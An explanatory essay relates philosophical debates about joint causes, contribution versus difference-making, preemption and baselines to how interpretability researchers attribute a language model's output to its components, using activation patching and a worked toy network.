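# Difference-making and the sharing of causal work: what it means to say that a component of a model caused its output

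## Joint causes, and the parts of a language model

Causal attribution inside a neural network tries to identify which of the network's internal parts are responsible for a given output. The network is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such models compute their outputs, often claim that a particular part recalls a fact or copies a name. Other people then act on these claims by editing the part, monitoring it, or disabling it to try to stop the behaviour attributed to it.

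No part of a language model produces an answer alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a researcher who concludes that one layer of a model "retrieves factual knowledge about Paris". The experiment may be sound without showing whether that layer is enough to produce the answer or is one of several mechanisms that produce it together. A model has thousands of components, which are parts that an experimenter can change individually, and many of them are active during every answer. This raises the question of what it means to say that one of them caused the answer.

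### Causes that need each other

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nearly every disease has many causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, begin with the example of a light switch. A light needs a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb as well as a switch, yet when someone flips the switch and the light goes on, everyone calls the switch the cause. If a storm has brought down the power lines, flipping the switch does nothing. Rothman and Greenland think the switch gets the credit because it is usually the last factor to act and the only one anyone has to touch. People forget about the wiring once it is installed, and they remember the bulb when it burns out.

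The switch, the power, the wiring and the bulb are joint causes, which are factors that produce an outcome together, though none is enough alone. Rothman and Greenland call a set of factors a sufficient cause if it is enough to produce the outcome and every factor in it is needed. The same outcome can have several sufficient causes (a match and a candle would also light the room), and one factor can belong to more than one of them.

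When causes act jointly, the percentages of an effect attributed to each can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies Rothman's scheme to evolutionary biology, gives the example of five factors that are all needed to keep the lights on at home, and credits the system with "500% causality". Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If these differences are all causal, the people who do both would have had a rate of 3 had they never smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 of their cases, or 75%. Had they never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 142% because some cases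 needed both smoking and drinking and are counted twice.

Scientists have made the mistake of assuming that the shares due to different causes can't add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied by adding up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and found that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland don't defend the 40% figure, but they call the rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. Someone who reads that one component accounts for 70% of a model's answer would make the same mistake by inferring that everything else can account for at most 30%.

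### What would have happened otherwise

The cancer sums depend on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Rothman and Greenland define a cause counterfactually, as an earlier event or condition without which the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later, with the other conditions held fixed.

A counterfactual test rules out factors that were present but made no difference to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* retells the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either. The same can be true of a model's components, so a component's high activity while the model answered does not show that the answer depended on it.

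The clause about other conditions matters as much as the rest of the definition. Rothman and Greenland borrow a story about yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain develops the trait, so he calls it genetic. His neighbour keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds yellow corn and some white, and calls the trait a matter of diet. Each farmer is right about what made a difference on his own farm. The biology is the same on both farms, but the farmers make their comparisons against different background conditions.

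Observation alone will not settle a counterfactual. In the usual example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on bad weather, because air pressure drives the needle and the storm separately. We need an intervention, meaning a change to a single factor that overrides whatever normally sets that factor and can affect the outcome only through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical". Giving patients a drug can fail the last requirement. If they recover because receiving a pill made them expect to feel better, the experimenter has changed the outcome by a route that bypasses the drug.

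With interventions in hand, the effect of a factor X on an outcome Y becomes a subtraction:

effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background B = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

The word "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody set the value rather than just observing it. The background B has to appear because the same change in X can move Y by different amounts depending on the other causes. If 1 means light and 0 means darkness, flipping the switch has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 when the power is on. When the power lines are down, the effect is 0 − 0 = 0, even though the switch and its wiring are the same.

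Neural networks suit this treatment unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, and an intervention as the replacement of one of those rules by a constant. Overwriting a component's output meets the surgical requirement more or less by construction, because the new value doesn't depend on anything upstream and the change can spread only through that output. The paper adds that researchers can measure and set a network's variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. In one sense, it points out, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can inspect every number and every rule. But we lack an account of them that a person could understand and use, so two researchers can agree on every number in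 a run and still disagree about which component caused the answer.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds to these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream, and describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Both terms are now common, and both are metaphors for arithmetic. A layer reads by taking weighted combinations of the numbers in the stream, and writes by adding new numbers to it.

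The components that write to the stream are attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, mixes information from those tokens in those proportions and writes the mixture into the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output. Neurons belong to MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and writes a fixed pattern back, scaled by the function's output.

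Even a small language model has many parts. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. MLP neurons are far more numerous. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers at each position, and that even a small model's stream may be hundreds of numbers wide. If the stream were 500 numbers wide, each MLP layer would have 2,000 neurons.

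Since every component adds its output to the same stream, what arrives at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = token's initial numbers + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model multiplies this final list by a table of weights to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a score for that token as the next one. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Transformers also rescale the stream at several points, which is called layer normalisation, and the size of the rescaling depends on everything in the stream. Barez and colleagues follow common practice in treating it as a fixed multiplier for any given input. This keeps the sum simple, but it is an approximation.

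However, later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones, because each component's input includes everything that earlier components wrote. A head in the second layer can therefore change the answer without directly favouring any word, by changing what a head in the tenth layer writes.

### The gap between two logits

Explaining a model's answer requires choosing a number to explain. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They used two measures. Much later work relies on one of them, the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value means the model prefers "Mary".

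The logit difference has a convenient reading in terms of probability. Softmax divides both names' exponentiated logits by the same total, so the total cancels when one compares them, and, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out,

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log p(Mary) − log p(John)

Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference isn't affected by the scores of those other words, or by a component that raises the scores of all names equally. It is therefore a good measure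 of why the model chose Mary over John, but a poor measure of why it produced a name at all.

### A network with three components

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. In this one, Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier heads, called S-Inhibition Heads, steer them away from the wrong name. The circuit also includes Backup Name Mover Heads, which normally do not move the name to the output but start doing so if an experimenter knocks out the regular Name Movers.

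A made-up network with three components has the same basic structure as that arrangement and is small enough to work out by hand. Its output is a single score, which one can think of as the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. The Enabler, E, comes first and writes nothing to the score, but the other two write nothing without it. The Primary, A, comes next. The Backup, B, comes last, so it reads A's output, and it writes less when that output is present.

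| Component | Condition | Writes to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler E | always | 0 |
| Primary A | E works | 3 |
| Primary A | E is missing | 0 |
| Backup B | E and A both work | 1 |
| Backup B | E works, A is missing | 3 |
| Backup B | E is missing | 0 |

A missing component is one whose output somebody has set to zero, and it writes nothing itself. For those who prefer a formula, let E, A and B each stand for 1 when the component works and 0 when it is missing. Then

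score = E × (3A + 3B − 2AB)

where the last term is the amount by which B holds back when A is present. With all three at work the score is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, of which A writes 3 and B writes 1. A logit difference of 4 makes Mary about 55 times as probable as John.

The numbers are invented and cleaner than anything in GPT-2. Real heads do not switch neatly between two values, and a real enabling head may well write a little to the output on its own. But the table gives this network's behaviour in every possible condition, so people who disagree about the network cannot be disagreeing about the facts.

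Suppose the network has run normally, with a score of 4 in favour of Mary, and we want to know whether A or E was responsible, or whether B deserves a share. One way to answer is to measure difference, meaning how far the score would have moved if something else had been in the component's place. Another is to measure work, also called contribution or production, meaning how much of the 4 the component itself supplied.

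## Two questions about a cause: what it contributed and what difference it made

In the three-component network, A writes 3 of the 4 points in Mary's favour and E writes none, but if somebody removes E, all 4 points disappear. A contributed more and E made more of a difference, so nobody can say which one was responsible without saying which quantity they mean. Biologists and philosophers encountered this problem decades before anyone studied transformers, mostly while arguing about whether genes or upbringing matter more.

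### Bricks and mortar

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd if one man did all the mixing and his partner did all the laying. Lewontin thinks it is just as absurd to credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment. In his view, nobody can assign amounts to the causes of a single event when those causes interact.

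A and B in the network add numbers to the same score, so we can count 3 from one and 1 from the other. E supplies something A and B need to make those contributions, but it adds no number of its own to the score.

Biologists had a way around the difficulty, which was to stop asking about one person's height and ask about the differences between people. The analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for this, splits a person's distance from the average into parts:

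height − population average = genotype's deviation + environment's deviation + interaction + leftover

The genotype's deviation is the average height of everyone with that genotype, minus the population average. The environment's deviation is calculated the same way, using everyone who shares that environment. The interaction is the deviation of people who share both, minus the sum of those two deviations. The remainder covers measurement error and chance.

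Lewontin objects that this method answers a different question, and that its answer depends on who else is in the population. He imagines two genotypes that both do better as the temperature rises, but one improves faster than the other. Their lines cross in the middle, and their averages over the whole range are equal. If most of the population lives in the cold, one genotype will look consistently better, and the analysis will show a strong genetic effect with very little interaction. Over the full range, there is no average genetic effect and the interaction is strong. Crossing lines are common in real organisms too. Many of the lines cross in Lewontin's plot of the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures.

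People can mistake these figures for a guide to what would happen if they changed something. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes account for all of its variation in some population, a simple change in the environment could still transform it. Lewontin points out that otherwise nobody could treat an inborn error of metabolism. Holding one source of variation constant doesn't necessarily reduce the total either. If everyone moved to the same temperature, and the genotypes differed more than usual at that temperature, people would vary more than before.

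The same problem arises when we rank a model's components by how much of the variation across a set of prompts each one accounts for. A component that writes the same thing on every prompt accounts for none of the variation, even if the model couldn't answer any of the prompts without it. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, goes further than most critics and argues that the method is badly suited to measuring the strength of causes even across a whole population, which is what biologists usually use it for.

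### Jane's height

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, took up Lewontin's problem in 1988. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a reprint of that paper, starts with a case where asking for shares makes perfect sense. A particle accelerates under both gravity and electricity, and we want to know which did more. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. Suppose they pull in the same direction with strengths of 3 and 1. Then

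contribution of gravity = 3

difference made by gravity = (3 + 1) − (0 + 1) = 3

The answers match because the electrical force stays at 1 whether or not gravity is there. Examples like this make it easy to miss that "how much did gravity contribute?" and "how much difference did gravity make?" are separate questions.

The case of Jane, who is 60 inches tall, shows how the two questions differ. She needed both genes and food to grow at all, and Sober accepts that we can't measure in inches what each contributed on its own. But we can still ask what difference each made to her height, if we specify what genes or food she might have had instead. He argues from a table of three genotypes and three environments. In this version, the heights are invented and given in inches, and Jane is in the top left corner.

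| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 60 (Jane) | 61 | 68 |
| Genotype 2 | 62 | 63 | 70 |
| Genotype 3 | 70 | 71 | 78 |

Suppose Jane lives in Northfield, where people have genotype 1 or 3 and grew up in environment 1 or 2, with every combination equally common. Other genes from around town would have made her 10 inches taller, and another upbringing only 1 inch taller. In Southfield people have genotype 1 or 2 and grew up in environment 1 or 3. There, other genes would have added 2 inches and another upbringing 8. The deviations from the analysis of variance flip in the same way:

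| Jane's town | Average height | Deviation due to her genotype | Deviation due to her environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 65.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Southfield | 65 | −1 | −4 |

So Jane is short mostly because of her genes if she lives in Northfield, and mostly because of her environment if she lives in Southfield. Her body and upbringing are the same in both towns, and only her neighbours differ. Like the two farmers with their yellow-shanked fowl, the people of each town are right about the comparison they are making.

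Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim is incomplete until it specifies the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes contrastive views, on which causation relates a cause and an effect to an alternative to the cause, an alternative to the effect, or both. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, repeats a familiar example about the tennis player John McEnroe, whose tension made him serve awkwardly. The tension explains why he served awkwardly rather than gracefully, but not why he served rather than not serving. A logit difference includes this sort of contrast for the effect, with John as the alternative to Mary. Researchers still have to choose the alternative to the cause, which in a model is the baseline that replaces a component.

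### Height particles

Sober imagines a world in which Jane's height would divide into shares. Her genes and environment each send "height particles" to her body, and each particle makes her one inch taller. If 50 particles came from her genes and 10 from her environment, her genes contributed 50 inches and her environment 10. He conjectures from this that it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes produce their effect in a common currency. Gravity and electricity do, because both act by exerting a force, but as far as anyone knows, genes and environment don't.

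A rival view is that shares make sense whenever causes don't interact. Lewontin comes close to this when he says that we could assign amounts to causes only if they were completely independent. He also says that the analysis of variance reveals how causes work only under additivity, where a change in one cause has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Sober argues that additivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for the local answer he wants, one that depends only on the process that gave Jane her height and not on whom we compare her with.

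The table of heights shows that additivity is enough to determine what difference a cause makes, but not what it contributed. The table is additive, since moving from genotype 1 to genotype 3 adds 10 inches in every environment. We could generate it by giving the genotypes 50, 52 and 60 inches and the environments 10, 11 and 18. But giving the genotypes 20, 22 and 30 inches and the environments 40, 41 and 48 produces exactly the same nine heights. Jane's genes contribute 50 inches in the first version and 20 in the second. Nobody could tell the versions apart by measuring people, however many they measured.

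Additivity is not necessary either. Suppose the number of particles Jane's genes send depends on her environment, so that her genes sent 50 but would have sent 30 in environment 2. Genes and environment now interact, but we can still count 50 particles from Jane's genes and 10 from her environment.

Transformers are unusual in having something very like height particles, namely the numbers that components add to the residual stream. A and B interact in the small network, but we can still say that A contributed 3 of the points and B contributed 1. Counting points doesn't help us understand E, which contributed none.

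### A dog, a gust of wind and two bolts of lightning

Robert Northcott disputes the conjecture. In *Comparing apples with oranges* (2005), he argues that we can compare causes without a common currency, and that having one doesn't guarantee that we can compare them.

His example of two causes with no common unit is a small dog on a windy heath. Its owner calls, and it starts to run back. At the same moment, a huge gust blows it in the same direction. The call works on the dog's brain and the gust on its body, so we can't convert units of call into units of wind. Still, we can ask how much further the dog moved than it would have without the gust, and how much further than without the call, and compare the two distances.

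For the opposite case, Northcott imagines two chemicals in the primordial soup that will react only above a certain energy. Two bolts of lightning, one bigger than the other, strike together. Neither has enough energy to start the reaction alone, but together they do. Northcott thinks it is a mistake to give the bigger bolt more of the credit, even though the bolts' energies can clearly be measured on the same scale. The reaction either happens or doesn't, and each bolt alone would have produced none of it, so the bigger bolt did not produce more of it than the smaller one.

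His criterion is "separability", which requires that at least one of the causes could have produced some of the effect without the other. The call and the gust are separable in this sense, but the bolts are not, and neither are genes and environment. Northcott allows that we can compare inseparable causes relative to particular alternatives. A speaker needs both a brain and vocal cords, so neither matters more outright, but a stroke may take away far more of someone's speech than a hoarse throat would.

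The lightning example doesn't refute the conjecture as Sober worded it, because he said that contributions need a common currency, not that a common currency is enough. But it is still a good reason for caution about models. A component that supplies most of Mary's logit doesn't necessarily supply most of the model's choice of Mary, because the choice, like the reaction, is all or nothing.

The dog is a harder case for Sober, but Northcott measures the strength of a cause by what would have happened without it, so he is measuring the difference it made. Sober never denied that we can compare the differences made by causes with no common currency, and he did so himself with Jane. If we ask about contributions instead, the dog ran part of the distance and was blown the rest. Both parts are measured in metres, which look a lot like a common currency. Northcott partly anticipates this reply.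 He suspects that even gravity and electricity share a unit only because both change the particle's acceleration, in which case having a common currency may just mean having a common effect.

The disagreement is sharpest over the height particles. Northcott, whose version of the example is about a plant, says in a footnote that the particles would help only if they had separable impacts on the plant's height. Suppose that each kind of particle arrives only when the other kind does. Taking away either Jane's genes or her environment would then remove all 60 inches of her height, so by Northcott's test the comparison is trivial. But 50 of the particles still came from one source and 10 from the other. Northcott's test works well for comparing differences but poorly for comparing amounts supplied, which were the subject of Sober's conjecture.

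Separability also doesn't always determine how much each cause contributed. With E at work, A and B are separable, since either would produce 3 points without the other. Together they produce 4, so A adds 3 points without B and 1 with B already working.

People still want to divide responsibility for single outcomes among their causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for two risk factors when the outcome has already happened. The method uses counterfactuals, so it bases the shares on the difference the factors made, not on a tally of contributions like a count of bricks.

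### Holmes and Watson

A cause can also be the only contributor to an effect and make no difference to whether it happens. In another of Sober's examples, Holmes kills a man while Watson stands ready and would have killed him if Holmes hadn't. Only Holmes contributed to the death, but he made no difference to whether the man died. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

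A's position is similar to Holmes's. It writes 3 points, but removing it lowers the total by only 1, because B then writes 3 instead of 1.

In overdetermination, unlike preemption, two or more causes act and each is sufficient for the effect. McDonnell's example is a firing squad of eight who each hit the prisoner with a fatal shot. No single member made the difference between the prisoner living and dying, though the squad as a whole did. But McDonnell says that each member contributed, because each put a bullet in him.

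McDonnell uses "contribution" more loosely than Sober does. For McDonnell, anything that makes any difference to how an effect comes about contributes to it. If a dog barks as a rock hits a window, and the sound shakes the glass imperceptibly, the bark has contributed to the way the window broke. McDonnell reserves "making a difference" for making the particular difference that people care about, such as whether the window broke at all. So he distinguishes any difference from the one that matters to us, while Sober distinguishes making a difference from doing causal work. A head that changes a logit by a thousandth has contributed in McDonnell's sense, even if it only did so by slightly changing another head's output.

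### One kind of causation or two

The Holmes and Watson case is a problem for the view that causing something just means making a difference to it. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* starts from the simplest version of that view, in which one event causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. That definition implies that Holmes did not cause the death, which is plainly wrong.

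Defenders of the view have tried several repairs. One is to look for a chain of dependence. Suppose Watson goes home as soon as he sees Holmes fire. From then on, the death depends on the bullet's flight, and the bullet's flight depends on Holmes, so we can connect Holmes to the death in two steps.

This fails if the backup is already under way. In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and smashes it. Billy's rock is right behind, so the smash doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight. Without her, the bottle would have broken slightly later, and Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause, which counts anything that brings a disease forward, would make her a cause for that reason. Hall objects that a puff of wind can also alter the timing without being what broke the bottle. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo,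 in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and an engine. If Suzy's rock had strayed in the slightest, the Smart Rock would have broken the bottle at the same moment and in the same way. Suzy's rock stays on course and breaks the bottle, but nothing about the breaking depends on her.

Hall takes a more promising repair from the philosopher David Lewis, which is to look at the process itself. If Billy had stayed at home, the breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw, and her throw and her rock's flight would have been the same apart from trivial details. If only features within a process make it causal, then Billy's presence can't stop her throw from being a cause.

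But the opposite kind of case counts against that idea. Suzy is flying a bomber. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she goes on to bomb her target. Without Billy there would have been no bombing, yet nothing passes from him to Suzy. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. If the enemy pilot had been about to receive orders to go home, Billy's shot would have made no difference, even though everything in the two cockpits could have been the same.

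Difference-making also causes problems in chains of events. Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips and gets there too late. The window would not have broken if he hadn't tripped, and he would not have tripped if he hadn't run. It doesn't follow that his running helped to break the window.

Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, or difference-making, which means that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, which means that the cause brings the effect about. Production runs through connected steps and is a matter of the process itself, and if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C. Dependence need not have any of these features. Suzy's throw produced the shattering of the bottle, even though the bottle would have shattered without it. The bombing depended on what Billy did in his fighter,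 but he did not help produce it. Ordinary causes usually stand in both relations to their effects, so people rarely notice that there are two.

Production is harder to define than dependence, and Hall defines it only tentatively. He asks which events at a given moment would have been enough to lead to the effect, under the laws of nature, if nothing else had been happening. If only one set of events would have been enough and every event in it was needed, its members are the producers at that moment, as long as tracing the effect back through intermediate stages leads to the same events. When Billy also throws, more than one set may qualify. Hall then looks for a matching process in simpler surroundings and applies the result to the original case. Suzy's throw counts as a producer because a nearly identical throw would clearly have been one if Billy had been absent. Hall admits that he has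 not said how similar the processes must be, and he is more confident of the distinction between production and dependence than of this definition.

He also argues that the two relations have different uses. Suppose someone wants their team to win and knows it will win if they stay on the bench and probably lose if they play. They should stay on the bench, even though playing is their only chance to help produce a win, because the win depends on their not playing. Decisions should follow dependence, unless the person cares about having done the thing themselves. Explanations require both relations. Suzy's rock is what broke the window, but to explain why it broke even though Billy set out to stop her, we have to mention that he tripped. By the same reasoning, someone deciding whether to disable a component needs to know what depends on it, and how much it wrote is at best a clue to that.

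### Whether difference-making is enough

Hall counts dependence as a kind of causation, alongside production, because he sees no other way to make sense of absences as causes. A plant can die for lack of water, for example, but a lack of water doesn't produce anything. He still has some sympathy with the objection that only production is really causation. Nobody hesitates to call Suzy a cause of the broken bottle, whereas the people he asked disagreed about whether Billy was a cause of the bombing.

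Others think difference-making is enough. James Woodward defends an interventionist version in *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), where X is causally relevant to Y if some intervention on X, in some background circumstances, would change Y. This condition is easy to satisfy, which helps with preemption. Removing A when B is missing takes the score from 3 to 0, so A is relevant even though B makes up for most of its absence in the normal run. Woodward concedes that relevance alone tells us little. We also want to know which changes in X lead to which changes in Y, and under what conditions. He thinks a detailed enough account of this can capture much of what people want from a mechanism.

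Woodward uses a billiards example against those who look for a physical connection instead. A player chalks the cue, and some of the chalk rubs off on the cue ball and from there onto the eight ball, which drops into the pocket. An unbroken physical process leads from the chalk to the pocketed ball, but the chalk isn't why the ball went in. A component that raises the logits for Mary and John by the same amount is like the chalk, because it has a path to the output but doesn't affect the preference for Mary. The example is a weaker objection to Hall, because his definition doesn't count the chalk on the ball as a producer if the same strike would have sunk the ball without it.

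Woodward allows that ordinary people may not think about causes only in terms of difference-making. He describes an experiment in which Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks showed people moving objects that seemed to collide. When people were asked whether one object looked as though it had made the other move, their answers depended on the timing of the contact and not on whether the second object was more likely to move after a collision than without one. When they were asked how necessary the collisions were, their answers depended mostly on that difference in likelihood. Woodward connects the two patterns with the two ways of thinking about causes, though he notes that this reading is his own. The result suggests that people's judgments reflect Hall's distinction, but it can't show whether causation itself comes in two kinds.

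Stathis Psillos and Stavros Ioannidis (2019) argue in *Mechanistic Causation* that difference-making is more basic than production. They criticize philosophers who explain production through "activities" such as pushing, bonding and dissolving, which are supposed to be something beyond the things involved and their properties. When salt dissolves in water, they reply, the dissolving is the change in the salt, not what produces it. They also argue that explaining how an activity produces its effect by pointing to smaller activities inside it raises the same question about the smaller activities. On their view, a mechanism is a network of difference-making relations, and they use the history of scurvy prevention to argue that evidence for a mechanism is simply evidence for such relations.

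The point about activities applies to interpretability, where researchers often say that heads "copy", "move" or "suppress" things. If Psillos and Ioannidis are right, the evidence that a head does any of these things consists of facts about what would change if something else did. Their argument doesn't solve the problem of preemption, which they list among the known problems for difference-making. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys the main philosophical accounts and finds that none reduces causation completely to something else, though some can complement each other.

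At least in the small network, a defender of difference-making can work out what each component contributed from the differences it makes. If somebody removes A but holds B's output at 1, so that B can't make up for the loss, the score falls from 4 to 1. The difference is 3, which is what A wrote. If they remove E and hold the outputs of A and B at 3 and 1, the score stays at 4. The difference is 0, which is what E wrote. When the other components can respond, the differences are 1 for A and 4 for E. Holding the other outputs fixed recovers the contributions because the score, unlike Jane's height, is a sum of what the components write. Anyone who says how much difference a component made therefore has to say which other components were held fixed and which could respond.

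## Measuring the difference a component makes against a baseline

To measure the difference a component makes, researchers usually run the model normally, run it again with the component's output replaced and the later components free to respond, and subtract one result from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that deal with the landmark, a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, which are the numbers its components produce. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether "Rome" has become less likely relative to "Paris".

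Copying an activation from one run into another like this is called activation patching. Ablation is a looser term for replacing an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to remove its effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) average the resulting change in the output over many pairs of prompts, ignore its sign, and call the result the component's "contribution", though in Sober's terms it is a difference.

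Before an experiment, the researcher has to choose an input, an output measure, a component and a replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as an output measure. Probabilities can exaggerate or hide an effect, because adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse, because it changes only when the answer flips, and the component that happened to flip it then gets all the credit. The logit difference can also mislead. If an altered model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, a patch that simply breaks the model will lower the wrong answer's logit, and the researcher may mistake the damage for a partial recovery.

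An ablation can fail to isolate the component it is meant to remove. Writing zeros into part of an attention layer's output does not remove a single attention head, because the layer has already mixed its heads together by that point. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this method with zeroing the head before the mixing. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing before the mixing gave nearly the same ranking on two separate sets of data.

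Running the model again for every component also takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A popular approximation called attribution patching estimates every effect at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. The estimate can be badly wrong if the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation. For example, an attention weight close to 1 may barely change when an activation changes slightly, but drop sharply when that activation is fully replaced. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to pick out candidates, which they then test with real patches.

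### Removing and restoring

Researchers can start from a normal run and spoil one component, or start from an altered run and repair one. For a component C and an output measure Y, these give two measures:

removal effect = Y(normal run) − Y(normal run with C's altered value)

restoration effect = Y(altered run with C's normal value) − Y(altered run)

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure noising, which tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and the second denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use the statistical terms "natural indirect effect" for the removal effect and "pure indirect effect" for the restoration effect. They warn that Judea Pearl's original definition uses "natural indirect effect" for the restoration effect, so the formula is a more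 reliable guide than the name.

In the three-component network, the baseline is zero. To measure a removal effect, we set one component's output to zero and let the other components work normally and respond to the change. To measure a restoration effect, we set all three outputs to zero and then return one to its normal value.

| Component | Removal effect | Restoration effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler E | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
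| Primary A | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Backup B | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 |

The removal effects add up to 6, although the score is only 4, for the same reason that smoking and drinking accounted for 142% of the cancers. E has the largest effect when removed and the smallest when only its output is restored. It is necessary, because the whole score disappears without it, but not sufficient for any of the score. A is nearly the opposite, because without it the score is still 3 points in Mary's favor, and its output alone restores 3 points.

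The word "sufficient" can mislead here, since A's normal output is 3 only because E was working when we recorded it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Spoiling the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. But restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head and both words.

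E's measured effect of zero also depends on how we altered the run. We held A and B at zero, so they couldn't use E's signal when we restored it. If we had set only E to zero and let A and B respond, restoring E would have regained all 4 points.

Similar reversals occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts of the Mary and John type, where the altered prompt had three different names, so none was repeated. One Name Mover Head had a restoration effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but a removal effect of only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Like A, it matters less when the rest of the model is working normally. Nine earlier heads, which help detect a repeated name and its position, behaved more like E. All nine were in the top 26 by removal effect, but only one was by restoration effect. A researcher who used only one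 of the two measures would have missed either the heads that write the answer or the heads whose output they use.

### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda explain these reversals by comparing circuits to logic gates. In an AND arrangement, a later component works only if it receives signals from two earlier ones. Removing either signal breaks the behaviour, while restoring one does nothing as long as the other is still altered. In an OR arrangement, either signal is enough, so removing one does nothing and restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

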